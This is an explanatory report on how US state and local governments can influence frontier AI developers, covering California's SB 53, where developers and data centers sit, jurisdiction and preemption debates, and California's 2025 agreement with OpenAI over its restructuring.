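# State and local power over frontier AI developers

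## Where frontier AI developers are, and which governments can reach them

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models, and most of them keep their researchers within about an hour's drive of San Francisco. Their data centers, which house the chips used to train and run the models, are mostly in other states. This spread gives state and local governments in the United States several ways to influence the same few companies. States write laws on safety, employment and consumer protection, and their attorneys general sue companies that break them. Counties and cities grant or refuse building permits. State commissions oversee electricity rates, and public agencies buy software. Whether any of this changes how a developer builds or tests a model depends first on which government deals with which part of the company.

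### What a frontier developer is

"Frontier" models are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Lawmakers needed something they could measure, so they chose computing power. Under *California SB 53* (2025), the first American law written for these companies, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning. A chip of the type that filled the big training clusters of 2024 carries out roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would reach that threshold in about a month. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

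Computing power is only an indirect measure of capability. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) pointed out that the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the law's computing threshold at the time, and that better algorithms could allow risky models to fall below it too. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions.

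Very few companies qualify. *What is California's AI safety law*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Brookings, estimates that five to eight do. That number is plausible, but the explainer appears to be mistaken in saying that no existing model meets the threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. This is hard to reconcile with its own estimate, because the law doesn't cover a company that hasn't begun to train such a model. It also conflicts with Singer and Phillips-Robins, who cited outside estimates that OpenAI and xAI had already crossed the threshold by October 2025.

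### Why they cluster around San Francisco Bay

How concentrated the industry is depends a good deal on the measure, and by number of workers it is only moderately concentrated. The property firm CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026) reports 98,699 people with AI skills in the Bay Area as of June 2026, compared with 67,949 in the New York area and 41,591 in Seattle. The Bay Area's share is about 13% of the total for the United States and Canada. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) gives it the same share of American AI job postings a year earlier.

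Funding is far more concentrated. *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025* (Dowd, 2026) reports that Bay Area firms raised 53.4% of the money that went in 2025 to American AI startups using Carta, a company that keeps share registers for startups. SaaStr's *The Bay Area now takes 51% of every AI venture dollar*, which also uses Carta's data, puts the share at 51.5% for the twelve months to June 2026. Worldwide, the region received 60% of all AI funding in 2025, or $126 billion, according to *AI Investment Doubles to $211B as Bay Area Cements Role* (2026), a release from HumanX, a conference organizer working with the data firm Crunchbase. Carta's figure may be lower because it covers only the startups that use its software.

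The highest figure comes from Jain's *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, an analysis on an investor's blog. At the end of 2025, the Bay Area held about 91% of the total value of the world's 97 generative-AI "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion). That share mostly reflects two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which accounted for about $677 billion of the $778 billion that established firms in the group gained that year. The 91% is therefore misleading as a measure of the wider AI economy, but it is probably the most relevant of these figures for governing the frontier, which consists of a few companies.

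The usual explanation for why frontier AI developers cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area has three parts, which reinforce one another. First, skilled people already live there. CBRE lists Stanford and Berkeley among the region's strengths, along with the highest average tech wage in North America, $195,142. Second, engineers can change employers without moving, which attracts more engineers and employers. Third, existing firms supply founders and staff for new ones. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, hiring in part from Google, and in 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in the same city.

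The Bay Area also received half the money that investors committed to American venture funds over the past decade, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025). Funds of $500 million or more now hold 58.7% of the industry's uninvested money, up from 39.9% ten years earlier. Training a frontier model requires very large investments, and PitchBook notes that smaller markets without local capital struggle to keep their best companies.

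The industry shows some signs of spreading beyond the Bay Area. In 2026, new venture managers closed more funds in New York than in the Bay Area for the first time in twenty years, according to *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026). But that concerns where new investors set up, and the laboratories are still signing leases in San Francisco. OpenAI's hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive took another 115,000 square feet downtown in November, according to *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026). *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) relays a property-data report in which AI firms made up 46% of US tech office demand, with a single San Francisco district holding a quarter of it.

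### Six developers and their places

A frontier AI developer's headquarters, state of incorporation and data centers are rarely all in the same place. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, gives a San Francisco address and lists Delaware as the state of incorporation. Developers are generally headquartered in California, with the exception of Microsoft, which is based near Seattle.

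xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is hard to place in one state. It merged with his rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, gives a Texas address and lists Texas as the state of incorporation. The AI business has its own headquarters on Page Mill Road in Palo Alto, California, where two student journalists, Liu and Lindberg (2026), covered a protest in October in *“SpaceXAI Has Gotta Go” Protesters Gather Outside of SpaceXAI Headquarters*. Its computing is elsewhere. In *SpaceX*, Heffernan (2026), a market commentator bullish on the stock, puts the company's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and describes its expansion around Memphis, Tennessee, with a power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

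| Developer | Headquarters | State of incorporation | Large AI data-center sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | San Francisco, California | Delaware | Abilene, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; Saline Township, Michigan |
| Anthropic | San Francisco, California | Delaware | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon's); sites in Texas and New York |
| Google (Alphabet) | Mountain View, California | Delaware | Council Bluffs, Iowa; The Dalles, Oregon; central Ohio |
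| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Delaware | New Albany, Ohio; Richland Parish, Louisiana |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Palo Alto, California; parent company at Starbase, Texas | Texas (parent company) | Memphis, Tennessee; Southaven, Mississippi |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Washington | Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin; Fayetteville, Georgia |

Except for xAI's, the listed sites are large ones that the companies or their suppliers had announced by the start of 2026, and each company also uses others. The incorporation entries for Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft are also as of the start of 2026. None of the listed sites is in California, which has most of the companies' staff but few of the largest data centers. Four of the six companies are incorporated in Delaware, which has neither most of the staff nor the largest data centers.

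### Four kinds of contact

A state has its closest contact with a developer through the company's headquarters and staff. The legislature can regulate the workplace, the attorney general can investigate and sue, and the state's courts can hear almost any claim against the company. A city council has less power, mainly over business taxes and the zoning of offices. This contact is valuable because, if the developer moved away, the people who train and test its models would have to agree to leave too. But the government also depends on the developer, because a government that taxes wealthy employees has its own reasons to keep them. *Anthropic and OpenAI are going public* (Bowers 2026), a June article on the planned listings, opens with nearly 1,300 San Franciscans who had just learned that they would soon be multimillionaires.

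Incorporation ties a company to a state much more loosely. A company chooses which state will charter it and need not have an office there. Courts everywhere generally apply that state's law to the company's internal affairs, meaning the duties of directors and the rights of shareholders. For companies chartered in Delaware, the state's legislature writes those rules and its Court of Chancery settles most disputes about them. The rules matter more than usual for AI because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a sizable stake can sue to enforce that balance. Delaware's attorney general has more say when a charity is involved. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page critical of the company, recounts how OpenAI, which a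 nonprofit controls, made a deal with the attorneys general of both Delaware and California before it restructured in 2025.

Different officials regulate buildings and their power supply. County boards and city councils decide on zoning and permits, and in some places voters decide by ballot. State environmental agencies license on-site gas turbines. A state utility commission approves the terms on which a data center buys electricity from private companies, while a city usually oversees the utility it owns.

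The company applying to build a data center is often not the AI developer that will use it. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies own that capacity. A county board negotiating over such a data center may therefore be dealing with a landlord or a cloud provider that has no control over how anyone trains a model.

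The only connection every state has to frontier AI developers is through their customers. A legislature can set conditions on products that the state's residents use, and an attorney general can enforce consumer law on their behalf. A state is also a customer, so its purchasing office can set terms for what agencies buy, as a private buyer could, without making rules for anyone else.

California's power over frontier AI developers may come as much from its market of some 39 million people as from the companies' presence in the state. Singer and Phillips-Robins emphasize that presence when they call California one of the two jurisdictions most able to bind these developers, along with the federal government. (Singer was a lead writer of the state report on which SB 53 draws.) But the definitions in SB 53 don't depend on where a developer is located. A developer in Austin or Hangzhou that passed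 the computing and revenue thresholds would meet them just as one in San Francisco would.

### What the law lets each government do

American states can legislate without permission from the federal government because they have a general authority, called the *police power*, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Congress can act only under powers that the Constitution lists, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people. The Supreme Court took a broad view of the police power in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), when it upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. A state would rely on the same authority to require AI developers to report dangerous incidents.

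Cities and counties have no such reserved powers. Their state creates them, and they have only the powers that its constitution and statutes grant. Some states grant these broadly, as California does by letting cities with their own charters, including San Francisco, run their "municipal affairs," though state law prevails on matters of statewide concern. Courts in other states, such as Virginia, read local powers narrowly and look for a specific grant. The United Kingdom and China are unitary states, so London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, have nothing like the police power of an American state. This is the main reason most of the evidence on this subject is American.

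*Preemption* occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute, by regulating a subject so fully that it leaves no room for the states, or by passing a law that a company could not obey while also obeying the state's. States can displace their cities' laws in much the same ways.

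The remaining question is which courts can hear a case. A court has *general jurisdiction* over a company that is "at home" in its state, and can then hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014) the Supreme Court held that a corporation is normally at home only where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business. Everywhere else a court normally needs *specific jurisdiction*, which covers claims that arise from or relate to what the company does in that state. (There is a wrinkle. Since *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* in 2023, a state may in some circumstances make companies consent to general jurisdiction as the price of registering to do business.)

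SpaceX is now both incorporated and headquartered in Texas, so a Californian court would probably turn away a lawsuit about a rocket accident on the Texan coast. The court would be more likely to hear a claim about how staff in Palo Alto trained a chatbot, or a claim by a Californian whom the chatbot harmed. A state that loses a company's headquarters therefore loses its reach over claims unconnected to the state, but not over most of the claims that an AI regulator would care about.

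Whether a state may regulate what a company does outside the state's borders depends largely on the Dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that judges have drawn from Congress's power over trade between the states.

### Three tests of leverage

A government has leverage over a developer when it can grant, refuse or attach conditions to something the developer needs. This is different from having legal authority over the developer. Three questions help to judge how much leverage a government has.

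A developer that refuses to comply with California's SB 53 risks a fine of at most $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as showing about $131 billion on hand. A $1 million fine would put little pressure on the company by itself, although the lawsuit and the publicity around it might put on more. A refused grid connection can instead delay a building that the company is counting on.

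*How easily can a developer move?* A developer can easily change its state of incorporation or official headquarters, but its staff may work elsewhere. SpaceX moved its charter from Delaware to Texas in 2024 and its headquarters from California soon after, and its AI staff still ended up in Palo Alto. A developer can move a data center to the next county while it is still being planned, but not once it is built, and Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. A developer cannot move its customers, so it can only stop serving them.

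*Does the demand affect how the company builds and tests its models?* A county might have strong leverage on the first two questions and use it to win quieter fans, a new water main or a larger tax payment. These may be worth having, but they don't change the model. A local board can't simply ask for safety evaluations instead. Permit conditions generally have to relate to the effects of the building, so a board that asked for evaluations in return for a zoning change would have to explain how they relate to land use.

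## Three views on whether states and cities should use this power

American politicians, investors and lawyers have argued about whether states and cities should use any leverage they have over AI developers since the spring of 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1 that summer, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, but the Trump administration and its allies have returned to it several times since. Some people want states and cities to act because Congress hasn't. Others want a single national rule for frontier models. A smaller group would accept a national rule only if it replaces the protection it removes.

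The rhetoric makes these positions sound further apart than they are. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, would leave states free to enforce general laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. The disagreement is mainly about who may regulate *development*, meaning how a company trains and tests a model and decides whether to release it.

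### The case for state action

Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote SB 53, set out the best-known version in a Washington speech in February 2026. Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) quotes it at length. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can do serious harm to the people of a state.
2. Protecting people from dangerous products is a normal job for a state.
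3. Congress hasn't done that job for AI, and it has a poor record on technology generally.
4. States should therefore act, at least until Congress does.

As evidence of Congress's poor record, Wiener cited its failure to pass laws on privacy, net neutrality and the protection of children on social media. He thought it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing about AI and also tell the states "you're not allowed to do anything about it either." Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Government Technology quotes him calling safety rules for products "a core pillar of state law for decades." That is fair, since states write most of America's product-liability law. But Congress has set national standards for some products, including cars and medicines, and Wiener's opponents think it should do the same for frontier AI. Voters elected Wiener to Congress in November,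 so he will soon be able to argue the point there (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*).

Alex Bores wrote New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, as a member of the state assembly. He told Tech Brew late in 2025 that a patchwork of state laws isn't a great outcome in the long run, and that lawmakers in different states had worked together to keep their laws similar. He framed the question as "is Congress solving the problem or not?" He saw no real campaign for a federal standard, only "a push to ban states from doing anything."

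Opponents reject the argument that states should act because Congress hasn't. Kevin Frazier argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that when a problem is truly national, Congress's inaction is not an invitation for states to act. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, likewise warn states against reading federal inaction as a "blank check." But states don't need an invitation, because they already have the police power, so opponents need another reason why states should not regulate frontier AI.

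In December 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general wrote to the Federal Communications Commission, which had raised the possibility of overriding state AI laws. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) argues that state offices are often the first to hear complaints, so they spot bad practices early and can respond quickly.

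This works best for harms that people notice. Someone who loses money to a deepfake scam can complain to a state office, and so can a parent whose child has had a sexual conversation with a chatbot. Consumers don't file complaints about a model that is still in training, so for dangers at that stage, closeness to the company's employees is more useful.

The best evidence that this view has bipartisan support has a similar limit. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to ask Congress not to override state AI laws in a defense bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) lists signatories from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, including Idaho, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah as well as California and New York. But Bonta's examples were scams, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and sexual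 roleplay with children, which most supporters of a national rule would also let states deal with, at least under their general laws. The letter shows that officials of both parties want to keep their own powers, but it is weaker evidence that they want to supervise how companies train frontier models.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington privacy group, has also opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

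Fewer people have made the case for cities and counties. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* treats data centers and AI rules as one problem. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI gives employers and landlords more power over workers and tenants, and that new data centers speed up its use. It concludes that communities should be able to insist that any data center they accept doesn't serve technology that harms people. The usual limits on permit conditions would make that hard for a county.

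The institute also warns that the administration wants to override local control so that companies can build faster. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaves room for this. In it, the administration promises not to seek preemption of state laws on data centers, with an exception for "generally applicable permitting reforms." Three months later, though, the White House asked Congress only to speed up federal permits and to leave state zoning alone.

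### Laboratories of democracy

Supporters of state action also argue that states can learn from one another. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote the best-known version of this argument in a 1932 Supreme Court dissent, which said that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Supporters apply this argument to frontier AI because nobody yet knows which rules make developers safer. They argue that fifty legislatures can try more ideas than Congress can, and that a mistake in one state is easier to correct than one in a federal statute. Other states, and eventually Congress, can then copy whatever works.

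Before passing SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safeguards against harm and set up a state board to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its author, Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure and leaves out the earlier bill's independent audits. Wiener predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that the audits could return under California's next governor. Illinois has since passed a law that requires them. Charlie Bullock points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, takes some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53.

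However, states can learn from each other's laws only if they try different things and somebody measures the results. Bullock describes the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. That helps companies that have to comply with all three, but it leaves less to learn by comparing them. Supporters of state action therefore can't fully have both the similar laws Bores wants and the benefits of experimentation. There were also no results to compare when Wiener spoke in February 2026. He said it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had been in force for about a month.

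Frazier accepts state experiments, but he wants states to give their laws expiry dates and have independent evaluators check them often. He also wants states to begin with measures that are unlikely to affect the models themselves, such as teaching people to use AI or setting standards for what agencies buy. Brandeis's condition was that an experiment should put only the state's own people at risk. Frazier's deeper objection is that a state's rule fails this condition if it changes a model that everybody uses, because the whole country then takes part in the experiment.

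### One state legislating for the nation

This objection is the core of the case for a national rule, and Frazier gives the fullest statement of it:

1. A frontier developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, because training a separate version for each state would cost far too much.
2. A state's rule about training therefore changes the product for the whole country.
3. People in other states can't vote for or against the legislators who wrote the rule.
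4. All states are equal, so none may govern the people of another, however large its economy.
5. Congress alone should therefore regulate the development of frontier models, while states regulate how people use them locally.

Frazier draws on the founding of the United States. Before the Constitution, New York charged fees to ships that passed through its waters, at its neighbors' expense. Virginia, with about a fifth of the country's people, had no more right than Delaware to direct national affairs. If California can set the terms on which developers train their models, he argues, Americans elsewhere are "under the thumbs of state legislators over which they have no control."

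Frazier also has to account for *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. He answers that a farmer can build separate pens for the Californian market, but a laboratory can't do a separate training run, because one may take months and cost a billion dollars. In an article from early 2026, he and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, add that models are sensitive to small changes in training. "Albany and Sacramento should not be dictating national standards," they write. The White House framework likewise calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon."

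The argument is strong against laws that dictate what developers train into a model. If a state required particular answers on a political subject, users in all fifty states would get them. Trump's order makes a similar complaint about a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, saying the law may force models to produce false results. The argument is much weaker against SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A developer can do that once without changing the model, and people in other states can read the published plan for free.

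Perault and Ramaswamy object even to disclosure requirements, because New York would make a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about decisions its staff made there. This burdens the company but takes little or nothing from voters in other states.

Frazier's point about consent is also weakened because people outside California elect most of Congress, which can override a Californian rule. Risks cross state lines too. New Yorkers had no vote on how a San Francisco company tests its models, but they would suffer if bad testing led to a disaster. Frazier accepts that some spillover between states is inevitable and that the Supreme Court tolerates it, but he thinks AI is a special case because people would lose so much if a bad state law delayed it.

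Supporters of a national rule disagree about how dangerous AI is. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, prepared the White House framework with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). Sacks's term as a special adviser ended days later, but he has continued to speak for the administration's approach. His main concern is competition with China. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, quotes him as saying that if America wants to win, "a confusing patchwork of regulation will not work." In September 2026 he said of public fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Frazier, by contrast, warns that AI has made it easier to create biological weapons, and cites this as a reason for exclusive federal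 control.

If Sacks is right, a light national rule gives up little, but if the danger is as serious as Frazier describes, banning states from regulating AI development leaves a gap until Congress acts. The White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules. Frazier and Thierer would go somewhat further than the White House and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, set guidelines similar to California's and New York's.

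### Small firms and the money behind the argument

Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, and they are most concerned about startups, which they call "Little Tech." A company of any size needs lawyers and compliance staff to meet a rule on safety plans or audits. A large company can spread that cost over its other business, but a startup that gives its product away can't raise prices to cover it. Leaving a state such as New York may not help, because anyone there can download an open model and run it, even if the developer has forbidden that. Perault and Ramaswamy conclude that state rules on development protect the biggest companies from competition.

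As evidence, they cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. This supports their claim that heavy rules hurt small firms more, but it isn't evidence about patchworks, because that law was a single rule for the whole European Union. An equally heavy federal law might do the same damage.

The point about small firms also has little force against SB 53, whose thresholds exclude almost every startup. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill, and they were criticizing an early version of the RAISE Act and two broader measures on algorithmic discrimination, one in Colorado and one proposed in California. Their argument is stronger against those two broader measures.

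They also doubted that the RAISE Act would make anyone safer. Bullock (2025) replied in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* that this is a policy judgment, and that New York's legislature had made the opposite one. He quoted the *Ross* opinion, in which Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such choices usually belong to "the people and their elected representatives." This is a good answer to who should weigh the benefits for New Yorkers, but it doesn't answer Frazier's question, which is about people outside New York.

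Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the outcome. It and other donors, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light regulation. According to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, the committee spent about $8 million against Bores in his congressional race, which he lost in June 2026. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) puts the committee's total fundraising at more than $100 million.

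Supporters of stronger safety rules also spend money on elections. Fortune (2026) reported in June that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on that year's elections, compared with $22 million from "pro-innovation" groups. It placed Anthropic on the side of more regulation.

Much of the detailed case for a national rule also comes from a small group of writers with ties to one another. Frazier has written with Perault and Ramaswamy for Andreessen Horowitz's policy newsletter. He works at the University of Texas law school and is a fellow of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. A grant from the Institute for Humane Studies, a classical-liberal foundation, paid for research help on his essay.

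OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any camp. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategist, Chris Lehane, describes the industry's turn to state lawmaking as "reverse federalism." The company has asked California to toughen a state law it once fought and has also asked for mandatory federal rules, while its president helps fund the campaign to override the states. Stan argues that OpenAI cares more about helping to write the rules than about which government writes them.

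### A national rule as a trade

Bullock, a researcher at the nonprofit Institute for Law & AI who calls himself "an AI safety guy," agrees with Frazier that the federal government should regulate frontier models. His reason has to do with what governments are able to do:

1. AI may create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. Dealing with them may take complicated regulation, and only the federal government has the staff, money and legal authority for it.
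3. An agency can't build up that ability in a few months.
4. Congress should therefore start now.

He uses Illinois to show what a state can't easily do. Its law requires large developers to hire outside auditors, but each developer pays its own auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. The law doesn't expressly let any agency write detailed rules to prevent this. The draft federal bill would make CAISI a regulator that could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules, and revoke licenses.

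In return for a federal system like that, Bullock would let Congress displace the state laws that serve the same purpose. He calls this "one-to-one" preemption, in which federal audits replace state audits and federal incident reports replace state ones. He considers it "a very reasonable compromise." The draft bill does not meet this standard because its wording would probably displace many other state laws on AI development without replacing them.

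He is more worried about laws that don't exist yet. He expects that as models become more capable, states will pass laws from 2027 onward that would have been politically impossible in 2026. The draft would block those laws for three years. States have so far passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a modest federal framework might stay in place long after it had become inadequate. Bullock therefore calls the bill "net-negative" as written, though he also calls it the best federal framework anyone has proposed.

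Bullock argues, against those who would rather leave the matter to the states, that federal officials will still intervene if Congress does nothing, and that they will make up the rules as they go. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The department made that decision without a statute designed for frontier AI to guide it, and Anthropic had no formal chance to contest it beforehand.

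Wiener would probably accept only part of this trade. He said in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard but shouldn't be the only one, because AI isn't "frozen in amber." This suggests a federal *floor*, a minimum that states may add to. Bullock's one-to-one trade sets a *ceiling* on the subjects it covers, since states could no longer go further than federal law on audits, for example. For Frazier, the trade gives the states too much, because they could still regulate development wherever Congress had not legislated.

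Bullock admits that the bill's value depends on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. Bullock thinks the legal powers would still be worth having, because a later or more worried administration could use them. But if a federal power that nobody uses replaces a law that a state enforces, the state has less protection in the meantime.

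### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on facts, though evidence can't settle how much say Californians should have over a product that everyone uses. One factual question is whether state laws change how developers build and test their models, or only what they publish. If the laws change very little, Bullock gives up less by trading them away, and Frazier has less to fear from them. Another is whether different states' laws conflict. If a developer can satisfy all of them with one set of documents, the patchwork argument is much weaker against frontier safety laws, though it may still hold against broader ones.

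Bonta's argument would be stronger if having the companies nearby gave California information or legal reach that other states lack. If California's power comes mainly from its market, New York or Texas could do much the same. The AI Now Institute's case for local control depends on whether refusing a data center restrains the developer or only moves the project to the next county. Bullock's trade makes sense only if Congress would replace what it removed and federal agencies would enforce the replacement. Wiener and Bores have both seen reason to doubt that.

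## Does being the home state give California extra power?

Florida, New York and Texas each have about 20 million residents or more, and their officials can regulate or sue any AI developer that sells to the public there. Being the home state gives California extra power only if its officials can do something that officials in other states can't. The best evidence comes from how states have dealt with OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated with the company over its corporate structure in 2025 and sued it in 2026. Officials in dozens of other states have also investigated or sued it.

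### How charity law reached OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a Delaware charter. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, and in December 2024 it proposed to free that arm from the nonprofit's control. A nonprofit's directors can't simply agree to this, because they hold its assets for a stated purpose (in OpenAI's case, making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity). A nonprofit also has no shareholders who could sue the directors for giving up those assets for less than they're worth, so American law mostly leaves such suits to state attorneys general.

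California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act covers nonprofits from other states if they are "doing business or holding assets in California," according to the recitals of the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement Bonta made with OpenAI. OpenAI's Delaware charter therefore did not exempt it. The act would also have covered a nonprofit run from Ohio with a laboratory in Oakland, because coverage does not depend on where a nonprofit has its headquarters.

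The headquarters mattered in practice because it was the reason so much of OpenAI's business and property was in California. Only the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over the restructuring. Texas officials had no part in the talks, even though the state had millions of OpenAI's customers and a huge data center under construction for the company in Abilene.

In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, local nonprofits and their allies asked Bonta to use this power to have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated May 15, OpenAI said the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its plans. Ten days earlier, though, it had dropped the idea of ending the nonprofit's control, a decision it said it made after talking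 with civic leaders and both attorneys general. That retreat was probably charity law's biggest achievement, and it came before anyone signed an agreement.

### What OpenAI promised

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the memorandum on October 27, 2025. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, which turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI made a series of promises in return.

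In paragraph 1, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit's headquarters in California and to put the new corporation's there too. But this promise is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and to the fiduciary duties of loyalty and care that both boards' directors owe under Delaware law. If the directors decided in good faith that the mission required a move to Texas, they could argue that paragraph 1 allowed it. Bonta described the promise more firmly, as "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

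Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must notify Bonta in writing at least 21 days before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state, to a change of control, to a change to the corporation's mission, or to a change that weakens its right to appoint the corporation's directors. If OpenAI leaves out required information, the notice doesn't count as filed. Bonta can't veto any of these changes, but he could use the three weeks to negotiate or go to court, and under paragraph 20 he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

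Paragraph 11 is the term that deals most directly with how OpenAI handles its models. It concerns the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't sit on the corporation's board. The committee is a real check, but it is internal to OpenAI, and Bonta can't order it to stop a release. He is entitled only to advance notice of material changes to its authority. The committee already had this power, so the paragraph preserved an existing arrangement.

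Under paragraph 18, senior members of the corporation must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission." Few regulators have regular meetings with a frontier developer's leaders. But the paragraph doesn't list records OpenAI must hand over, so Bonta depends a good deal on what the company chooses to share.

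Paragraph 24 of the memorandum sends disputes about it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides consent to that court's jurisdiction. If OpenAI left California, the state's courts would lose general jurisdiction over the company, but they could still hear a dispute over these promises. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing. Bonta therefore used the bargaining power he had in 2025 to get contractual rights that California would keep if the company moved its headquarters.

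The recitals refer to thousands of jobs, more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit to California, and tax revenue, and nothing in them presents the headquarters as useful for oversight. These benefits are good reasons for a state to want a company to stay, but they also give state officials a reason to go easy on it.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced her own terms with OpenAI the next day. She obtained much the same promises on nonprofit control and the safety committee, along with advance notice of major governance changes. Only California obtained the headquarters promise. Delaware has almost none of OpenAI's staff, so the safety terms evidently depended on the states' authority over a charity, not on being the company's home. No state has the same authority over Google, Meta or Anthropic, because no charity controls those companies.

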